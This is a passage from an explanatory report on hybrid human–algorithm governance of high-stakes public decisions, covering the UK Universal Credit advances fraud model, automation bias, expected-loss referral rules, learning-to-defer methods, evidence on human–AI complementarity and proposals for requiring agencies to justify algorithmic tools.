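# Hybrid governance of high-stakes decisions made with AI

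## The three parts of a hybrid regime

Hybrid governance divides the work on decisions that can seriously harm someone among an algorithm, a person and a regulator. The algorithm, called a decision aid, scores a case or recommends an outcome. The person, called the reviewer, must accept, change or reject the algorithm's output. The regulator examines how the two perform and revises the rules that govern them. The regulator can be a licensing agency, a court, a legislature or a review unit inside the organisation that runs the system. Such regimes operate in medicine, criminal courts, child protection and welfare.

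### One request for money

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid new claimants 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or a little under £600 each. Online applications had earlier attracted large-scale fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, put the number of suspected false claims at 100,000 in about 18 months.

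A machine-learning model now scores requests before payment. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the score as the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the model rates the request low-risk and no other fraud control stops it, the department pays automatically, usually on the same day. A high-risk request goes to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, to keep them from assuming that every case in the queue is suspect and to find fraud that the model misses. Claimants can appeal a refusal or ask again.

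DWP's claim that the model makes no automated decisions is true of refusals, but no employee looks at the requests that the model doesn't flag, which come from a much larger number of people.

The next part, revision of the rules, is less clear-cut. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compared how often the model flagged requests from different groups with how often staff then refused those requests. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. It flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests from both groups about equally often. DWP kept the model in service and decided to retrain it.

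This analysis became public because of outside pressure. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP did not sufficiently understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department then promised to publish its findings on bias. DWP kept the power to retrain the model. It announced the retraining in July 2025 and sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness a year later, with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

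The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked whether the model discriminates by nationality. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the department showed it, partly in confidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and the authority closed the case. That assurance is compatible with the figure of 2.27, since a model can flag one group more often through other features that correlate with nationality.

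### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would cause severe harm, when nobody could fully undo that harm, or when the decision affects a person's rights. A decision about a benefit advance of a few hundred pounds can meet all three conditions. A wrongly refused claimant may have nothing to live on until the first payment arrives, and a successful appeal comes after those weeks have passed. The decision can also affect the claimant's rights, because British equality law protects people from unfair treatment based on age.

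Reversibility is the condition that officials most easily overestimate. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a wider rollout of a scheme that matched Child Benefit records against airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. HMRC had dropped the pilot's early check of payroll records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants and that more than 8,000 people caught by the rollout were genuine and eligible. HMRC restored the payroll check within weeks and reinstated some payments automatically, but it could not undo the weeks families had gone without that income. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

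### What each part is for

The main arguments for using an algorithm are scale and consistency. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, which is slow for everyone and expensive at 1.4 million payments a year. A model applies the same weights to each request, whereas two employees might judge the same file differently. In DWP's own comparison, staff found fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in a random control sample. The direct savings are small, however. DWP told the committee that they came to less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals. Consistency also means that a fault in the procedure is repeated in every similar case, as happened to the Child Benefit families. Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding which tasks suit a machine.

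A reviewer contributes context and accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, gives the example of a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the claimant's declaration, or in which nobody has documented the hardship. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that a system pass such cases to a person, and warns that many systems have no way to do so. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this condition "tracing": it must be possible to follow the system's behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it.

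That human can hold different positions. A person in the loop decides or approves each case before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system as it acts by itself, and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a more distant position, over the loop, for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. One system can combine several of these positions. A flagged Universal Credit request has a person in the loop, while an unflagged one has only people over the loop, the analysts who study the random sample.

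Monitoring from on the loop is harder than it sounds. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose only job was to monitor the car and take over when needed, was watching a television programme on her phone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in 1983, when she pointed out that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

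An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The formal right to override does little to guarantee that reviewers will use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers could override the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the result, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare records and issued debt notices. Staff could stop a wrong notice, but their performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they sent out.

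The EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues four conditions that effective oversight requires: a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked, at least in part, the necessary information and freedom to override. In Robodebt, the intentions did not fit the role.

### Automation bias

Even a well-placed reviewer with time and authority may agree with the machine too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it: people overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. Researchers can measure the second form by recording a person's judgment before the advice appears and counting how often the person abandons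 a correct judgment to follow a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

Experiments from before 2025 found the effect among trained professionals. In a 2023 study that EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an earlier experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a machine's recommendations did about as well overall as those who did not, but did worse when the machine was wrong. Both groups did worse overall than the machine alone.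 The tools in these studies are now old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with newer ones.

Deference to machines may not be the whole explanation. Barot also reports a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice harmed doctors' diagnoses whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human. If so, the problem is partly that people see an answer before forming their own, and a reviewer who judges the case first has some protection. DWP's practice of hiding the score fits this reasoning. People can also trust algorithms too little. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts over the algorithm's, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high.

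Better tools may not make review easier. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who almost never see an error get out of the habit of looking for one. The evidence on haste is less settled. Barot links very short deliberation to closer agreement with the algorithm, while *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

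### Correction over time

The tool and the reviewer both change over time, so somebody has to monitor both and revise the rules. Adaptive regulation means writing rules to be revised on a schedule or when specified evidence appears. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) applied a strict version of this idea to 32 American government initiatives. In five of them, the agency had both committed in advance to re-evaluate the policy and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation.

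Some of the others changed rules without collecting fresh evidence, which McCray and his co-authors call "changing without learning". Other agencies collected evidence without changing their rules. The highway safety regulator, for example, produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change. The air pollution programme both collected evidence and changed its rules. Its reviews moved the standard for airborne particles from total suspended matter to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more harm. However, the reviews ran behind their five-year schedule, and several began only after lawsuits.

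By this test, HMRC clearly changed without learning, since its rollout removed a check without a formal assessment of the risk. DWP does better on evidence because its random sample keeps producing it. Its commitment to act is looser, because the 2025 assessment promised retraining but set no date. Instruments that bind a regulator more tightly, such as expiry dates and plans for change that it approves in advance, are part of institutional design.

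### Why layers protect less than they seem to

The parts of a hybrid regime do not work as successive filters, each removing most of the errors the last one let through. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer sees every case and catches 70% of the errors, so 150 remain.

Now suppose that half of the errors are easy to see, such as a misread date, while the other half look entirely plausible. The reviewer catches 70% of the easy half and 10% of the plausible half. The number that remain is

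0.30 × 250 + 0.90 × 250 = 75 + 225 = 300.

The reviewer actually catches 40% of errors, but a test built from easy errors would have shown 70% and led the organisation to expect half as many failures. The relevant measure is how often the reviewer misses errors the tool has made, and the cases that mislead a tool often mislead a person too.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. But a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the tool makes 500 errors, each reviewer catches 70% of them, and their misses are unrelated, 45 errors remain. If both reviewers tend to miss plausible errors, 225 remain. A better tool may not help either. If its errors fall from 500 to 250, but a single reviewer becomes less careful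 as a result and catches 40% instead of 70%, 150 errors remain, the same number as before the improvement.

These figures also overstate how much the reviewer helps, because they leave out the errors a reviewer introduces by overriding correct results. Such overrides in just 1% of the 9,500 correct cases would add 95 errors.

An audit comes last. If auditors check a random 2% of the 10,000 cases, or 200, they can expect to find about 6 of the 300 surviving errors, assuming they recognise every error they see. Four or five of those would be plausible errors. That is too few to show much, but after ten batches the auditors would have about 60 errors, some 45 of them plausible, and could tell the regulator what the reviewers keep missing. The audit would not help the other 294 people in each batch. Even a 10% sample, the rate the EDPS checklist gives as an example, would miss about 270. Only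 something that reaches every affected person, such as notice of the decision and a workable appeal, can help them individually.

In real regimes, the layers are also linked in other ways. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the request, so its statistics record a mistaken refusal as a success for the model. The model also learns from the outcomes of past advances.

The phrase "human oversight" therefore says little about how well a regime protects people. Four questions get closer to it:

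- What does the algorithm put out: a score, a category, a recommendation, or a place in a queue?
- What may the person do with it, and with how much time, information and freedom to disagree?
- Who can change the rules, and when?
- What did anyone measure: the accuracy of the tool alone, the errors that reviewers caught and added, or what happened to the people concerned?

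## Which decisions to give to machines and which to people

Engineers faced the question of what to automate decades before welfare agencies did. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. It included eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and the machines of the day. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once. Designers who took the Fitts list literally automated whatever machines did better and left the rest to people.

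*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list on the grounds that it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine outperforms a person at it. More elaborate methods fit only narrow settings. Some entries are out of date, above all the one that assigns inductive reasoning to people, since machine learning is a form of induction. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, and by 1962 Fitts was calling his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

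Updating the list would not fix it, because automating one part of a job changes the rest. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and that nobody may have thought about how to support those tasks. The easy tasks had kept the operator practised and up to date on the state of the plant. Without them, a skilled operator loses that skill, yet must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected such lists altogether on these grounds. (MABA-MABA, the list's nickname, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work together.

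Other work treats automation as a matter of degree. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything. Around the middle the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and one level up it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top it acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. An unflagged Universal Credit request belongs near the top of this scale and a flagged one near the bottom.

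The scale describes such arrangements well but gives no basis for choosing between them and doesn't explain how one system comes to use two levels for the same task. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that comparing average human and machine performance is not enough, because an organisation must also choose which cases to give to the algorithm. A model that is worse than a doctor on average may still be better on half the scans.

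### Referral by expected loss

The mathematics for choosing case by case came from work on machines that read printed characters. When a smudged letter could be an O or a Q, the machine could guess or reject the character, leaving it to someone else. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated this as minimising expected loss, with a loss fixed in advance for each kind of outcome. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the modern statement of his rule, under which the machine should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.1, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

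Chow's constant stands for everything that happens after a rejection. In a hybrid regime a person then decides the case, and people make mistakes too, so the constant has to give way to the person's own expected loss. The result is a referral rule, which settles which cases the machine decides and which go to a person:

refer if (reviewer's expected loss) + (cost of review) < (machine's expected loss).

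Suppose that a tool estimates the probability *p* that a case is positive, meaning for example that a scan shows cancer. A miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, in whatever unit the regulator prefers. The reviewer has 80% sensitivity, so she recognises 80% of positive cases, and 95% specificity, so she correctly clears 95% of negative ones. The three options then have these expected losses:

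- the machine clears the case: 100*p*
- the machine flags the case: 5(1 − *p*)
- a person reviews it: 1 + 0.20 × 100*p* + 0.05 × 5(1 − *p*)

| Risk | Machine clears | Machine flags | Person reviews | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.975 | 1.349 | Clear |
| 2% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.645 | Refer |
| 10% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 3.225 | Refer |
| 50% | 50.0 | 2.5 | 11.125 | Flag |

At a 2% risk, the machine's better choice is to clear the case, with an expected loss of 2.0. Human review has a lower expected loss of 1.645, made up of 1 for the reviewer's time, 0.4 for the positives she would miss and 0.245 for the false alarms she would raise, so the case should go to her. At a 0.5% risk, the machine should decide, because the loss from the reviewer's time alone is greater than the machine's expected loss.

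In the 50% row, having the machine flag every case is better than sending the cases to a reviewer, despite the common intuition that a person should take the cases that look like a coin toss. This is because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, and the reviewer would clear a fifth of the true positives at a cost of 100 each. With these costs, review is worthwhile at risks between about 1.6% and 15.2%. It saves the most at about 4.8%, where clearing and flagging would cost the machine the same. An agency with too few reviewers for the whole range can start there and work outwards. Swedish breast screening applies a related idea when it uses a risk score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

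The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps her 80% sensitivity when she works with the tool. If she instead defers to its reassuring advice and recognises only half of the positive cases, review at a 2% risk costs 1 + 1.0 + 0.245 = 2.245, which is more than letting the machine clear the case. The range of risks in which review is worthwhile shrinks to between about 2.5% and 6.8%. A more accurate tool can cause this kind of deference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. An agency therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy while they work with the tool, since earlier measurements may no longer apply.

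The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. If the tool estimates a 0.5% risk for cases whose real risk is 2%, it clears cases that a person should have seen, and nobody reviews them. Checking a random sample of cleared cases, like the one DWP sends to its staff, is one of the few ways to detect this error.

### Estimating the reviewer's errors

Human reviewers judge some kinds of cases better than others. "Learning to defer" methods use records of past decisions to estimate these differences and decide which cases to refer to a person. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). The older method, rejection learning, uses only the machine's uncertainty, so it will refer a difficult case even to a person who would do worse than the machine. Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every referral rate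 they compared, and that the best versions outperformed both the human decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the mathematics. Their system has a classifier, which predicts an answer, and a "rejector", which determines whether the classifier or the expert answers. Training requires three things about each past case: the information that the machine had, the correct answer, and what the expert decided. If every error costs the same and review is free, they prove that the best policy is to

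refer if P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | case).

This is the rule from the worked example with simpler costs, and it can easily include a charge for the expert's time. The expert may have information that the machine lacks, such as what a patient mentioned in the consulting room. The machine can do without that information as long as it has enough past decisions to learn where the expert tends to be right.

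One way to apply the policy is to train the classifier by itself, train another model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two probabilities for each new case. Raghu and colleagues did roughly this. Mozannar and Sontag show how this approach can waste a simple model's limited capacity. In their example, an expert judges the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fails to separate the cases in either. If the designers train it together with the rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and rewarding that answer in training whenever the expert was right.

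The tests behind these results rely largely on recorded or simulated expert decisions, which stay the same however the machine selects cases, whereas real experts may decide differently depending on the cases they are sent. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, began with a chest X-ray dataset in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When they set three deferral methods to refer about 10% of all cases, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. A designer would partly want this, since models are less accurate on rare conditions, but it gives the reviewer an unusual mix of cases.

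Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an unusual mix of cases affects people, using pictures of galaxies. The 226 participants each classified 150 images as smooth or not smooth. Those whose images came overwhelmingly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants who saw a balanced set. This held for both classes. The researchers suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt correct answers when the same one keeps coming up, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer is "B" five times running. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis. The task also required no expertise, so the size of the effect among radiologists is unknown. Still, a referral rule that assumes human accuracy is fixed can lower that accuracy through the cases it selects. Mixing in random low-risk cases, as DWP does, may help.

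Deferral leaves the reviewer without help on the hardest cases, because the machine gives no answer on those it refers. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes an alternative in which a person decides every case and the system chooses what information to show. It describes an earlier design by Ma and colleagues, which estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case and compares this with the machine's confidence. When the person seems more likely to be right, the system withholds its recommendation or shows it only after the person has judged the case independently. Such a design could keep the reviewer in the worked example at 80% sensitivity, but it gives up the savings from letting the machine decide easy cases alone.

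### Do people and machines do better together?

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the algorithm helps the person, and it is the relevant one wherever an organisation could legally and practically let either decide alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the question. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

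On average, combinations of people and algorithms did worse than the better party alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The algorithm usually helped the person, but using only the stronger party would have produced more correct answers. When tasks asked participants to choose from a fixed set of options, as most official decisions do, the combinations did worse than the better party alone (*g* = −0.27). They did better when tasks asked participants to create something (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could easily be due to chance.

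People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

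That explanation is a hypothesis, and results varied enormously between experiments. Many also used crowdworkers or students, who have less training than a radiologist and less at stake. The bigger limitation for referral rules is that only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the machine in advance. Their average was positive but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. The overall loss is therefore evidence against showing a person a recommendation on every case, but only weak evidence about sending each case to whoever is likely to judge it better.

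In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues think the experiments put people at a disadvantage. They reviewed the same 74 studies and found that a typical one had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants in such a study can't learn when the AI is reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes. Those tended towards a gain (*g* = 0.12) and the others towards a loss (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

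Feedback mattered more when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and with a gain of about 0.30 when there was, though the gain is based on only 24 effect sizes. One reading is that an explanation makes advice persuasive, while feedback lets people learn whether to trust it. But no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may differ in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

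Feedback is also harder to provide for the decisions where it would matter most. A radiologist may learn a year later whether a patient had cancer, but an official who wrongly refuses an honest claimant may never find out. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback impedes learning. A regulator who wants reviewers to improve would have to create feedback, for example by having specialists fully investigate a sample of cases and showing reviewers the results.

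Vaccaro's experiments predate today's language models, but trials with such models have mostly followed the same pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. More recent studies find that doctors benefit from using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it for a first or second opinion, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several diagnostic measures, though there was a substantial risk that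 unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

An AI system working alone can do much better than a doctor using it. *RareLens* (2026) describes a language-model system for rare diseases that fully succeeded from start to finish in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for physicians without it. The physicians using the system formed their own assessment before seeing its output, the usual protection against automation bias, but their success rate was still less than half the system's. Committing to an answer first can evidently make people too slow to abandon it. In practice, doctors also notice what the file leaves out, a contribution that a comparison on complete, prepared cases cannot measure.

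*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 65% of the time. Supporting citations, which many designers would add as a safeguard, made physicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. With a citation, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

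As models overtake professionals at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the category where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses. The accuracy argument for involving a person in every case is weaker for those decisions. A person may still improve accuracy on selected cases, and some arguments for human decisions do not depend on accuracy.

### Reversibility, contestability and disputed goals

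The referral rule accounts for reversibility through the loss assigned to each error. In the worked example, a false alarm had a loss of 5, which suits a flag that leads only to a second scan. If a flag leads directly to eviction or cuts off a family's income, a false alarm might be as harmful as a miss. With both losses set at 100, referring a case to a person gives a lower expected loss than leaving it to the machine at any risk between about 7% and 82%. The coin-toss case now goes to a person, with an expected loss of 13.5 compared with the machine's 50. Very low-risk cases still go to the machine, because the reviewer's occasional false alarms now carry such a large loss.

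A short delay, a provisional payment or a second source of evidence often protects people better than giving the decision to a person, because a human decision is no easier to undo than a machine's. In the Child Benefit scheme, the missing safeguard was a check of payroll records. Expected loss treats each error as a separate event, but when one fault cuts off thousands of families in the same month, they compete for the same helpline and appeal staff, and the harm grows faster than the number of errors. Limiting how many cases a new system may decide in its first weeks deals with that risk more directly than adding reviewers, who each see only a few files.

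A decision is contestable if the person it affects can learn the reasons, answer them, and reach somebody with the power to change the result. This is often a reason to have a human decide, but the human doesn't have to make the first decision. A machine could make it and an official could hear everyone who objects, which concentrates scarce human attention on disputed cases. This arrangement works for a parking fine, but it works badly when the harm begins at once, or when the people affected are too ill, poor or frightened to appeal, since their silence is not evidence that the decision was right. In those cases, there is a stronger argument for a human hearing before the decision takes effect.

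The official at the hearing also needs to see the evidence behind a risk score, because an official who has only the score can do little except trust it or ignore it. Checking the evidence can reveal, for example, that a bank record belongs to somebody else with the same name.

Disputed goals cause trouble at an earlier stage, because the referral rule needs numbers for the losses. If the loss from a miss is set at 50 instead of 100, the machine's expected loss at a 2% risk falls to 1.0, while the loss from review is 1.445. The case then no longer goes to a person, even though the tool and the reviewer are the same. No data can show whether 50 or 100 is correct when a miss means an injured child and a false alarm means an investigation of an innocent family.

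*Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) makes a well-specified objective one of the conditions for using machine learning in government. Disagreement about the objective is a weaker reason to leave a decision with people than some suppose, because officials also weigh misses against false alarms, usually without saying how, and two officials in the same office may do it differently. If the relative weight of the two errors is written down, a legislature or a court can at least reject it. A better reason is that the right trade-off may depend on circumstances nobody listed in advance, so that any fixed weighting would be wrong for many cases. Where the trade-off is the same for everyone and the public merely disagrees about it, an elected body should settle it, since neither a programmer nor a caseworker has much authority to do so.

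### The claimed right to a human decision

Some people hold that everyone is entitled to have a human make serious decisions about them, even if a machine would be more accurate. Several legal systems restrict decisions made by machine alone, which gives the claim some legal support, but its moral basis is harder to identify. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), law professor Aziz Huq examined four possible justifications: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that the state owes each person individual and reasoned treatment, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He concluded that none of them supports a general right.

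The accuracy argument for human decisions fails wherever the machine is more accurate. The argument from participation is stronger, but many human decisions offer little of it, such as those a benefits office sends by form letter, and an agency can invite evidence before a machine decides. The argument from individual treatment is weakened because officials also generalise from past cases to new ones. Huq proposes that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that about 20 of every 1,000 people given a 2% risk have the predicted outcome.

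Coglianese and Lai reach a similar position with a different argument. They compare digital algorithms with the decision procedures they would replace, including the human brain and the committee. Human officials get tired, forget things and hold prejudices, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to compare a proposed system with actual officials for each use, and to adopt it only if it demonstrably improves on them. Under this approach, anyone who assumes that a human decision is the safe default has to justify that assumption.

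Calibration is a weak substitute for what many defenders of a right to a human decision want, because it describes groups. A woman whose unusual circumstances appear nowhere in the data can receive a perfectly calibrated score and a completely wrong decision, and she could not challenge that decision by pointing to the calibration. A right to a calibrated decision would therefore have to come with a right to present new facts, and someone or something would have to assess facts that the model has never seen. There is still a reasonable case for giving this task to people, although language models have weakened it.

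The argument from dignity applies however accurate and well calibrated the machine is. It holds that a judge who sends someone to prison should have to face that person, understand what prison means, and bear responsibility for the sentence. A sceptic can reply that the defendant might prefer the decision with the lower risk of a wrongful sentence, and that dignity is little comfort to someone imprisoned by mistake. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them probably depends on the decision. Few people would demand that a human calculate their tax bill, but many would object to a machine taking away their children, even if it had an excellent record.

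In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price focus more on what the human is there to do than on whether people deserve to have a human involved. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the Fitts list, in which policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, assuming that their strengths will simply combine. They distinguish nine roles for the person, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, slowing a process down and taking the blame.

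The roles need different designs. A reviewer who is there to correct errors should get the cases where she is likely to do better than the machine, and perhaps should judge them before seeing its answer. An official who is there to hear a claimant needs time with that claimant, whatever the risk score, and the power to depart from the usual result. A law that merely requires a human decision could lead to either of these designs, or to one in which a clerk approves 200 recommendations a day and takes the blame for the wrong ones.

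## Institutional designs that researchers have proposed

Many governments have responded to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to take part in decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, and 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

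Green's first objection is that people cannot provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. In experiments, people who overrode an algorithm were usually wrong to do so, and explanations of an algorithm's output could make people trust it more even when it was mistaken. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green traces the difficulty to a problem Bainbridge identified, that operators are asked to check a machine that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

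This evidence dates from 2021 or earlier. The later review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the narrower claim that oversight is least dependable when the tool outperforms the reviewer. Agencies also have the most reason to buy such tools.

Green's other objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt and its buyers harder to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, who could have investigated properly but had not chosen the system. The police chief also blamed the officers, calling the investigation sloppy and noting that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

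Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it may never do so. This is a little unfair to the court, because a score can be one consideration among several, as a probation officer's report is. But experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest that seeing a risk score leads them to give more weight to risk and less to everything else, often without realising it.

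### Making agencies prove their case

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it, in two stages. In the first, it writes a report on whether the tool belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green would include police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

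| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | People, unless research shows that the tool helps them |
| Untrustworthy tool | People, unless research shows that the tool helps them | People only |

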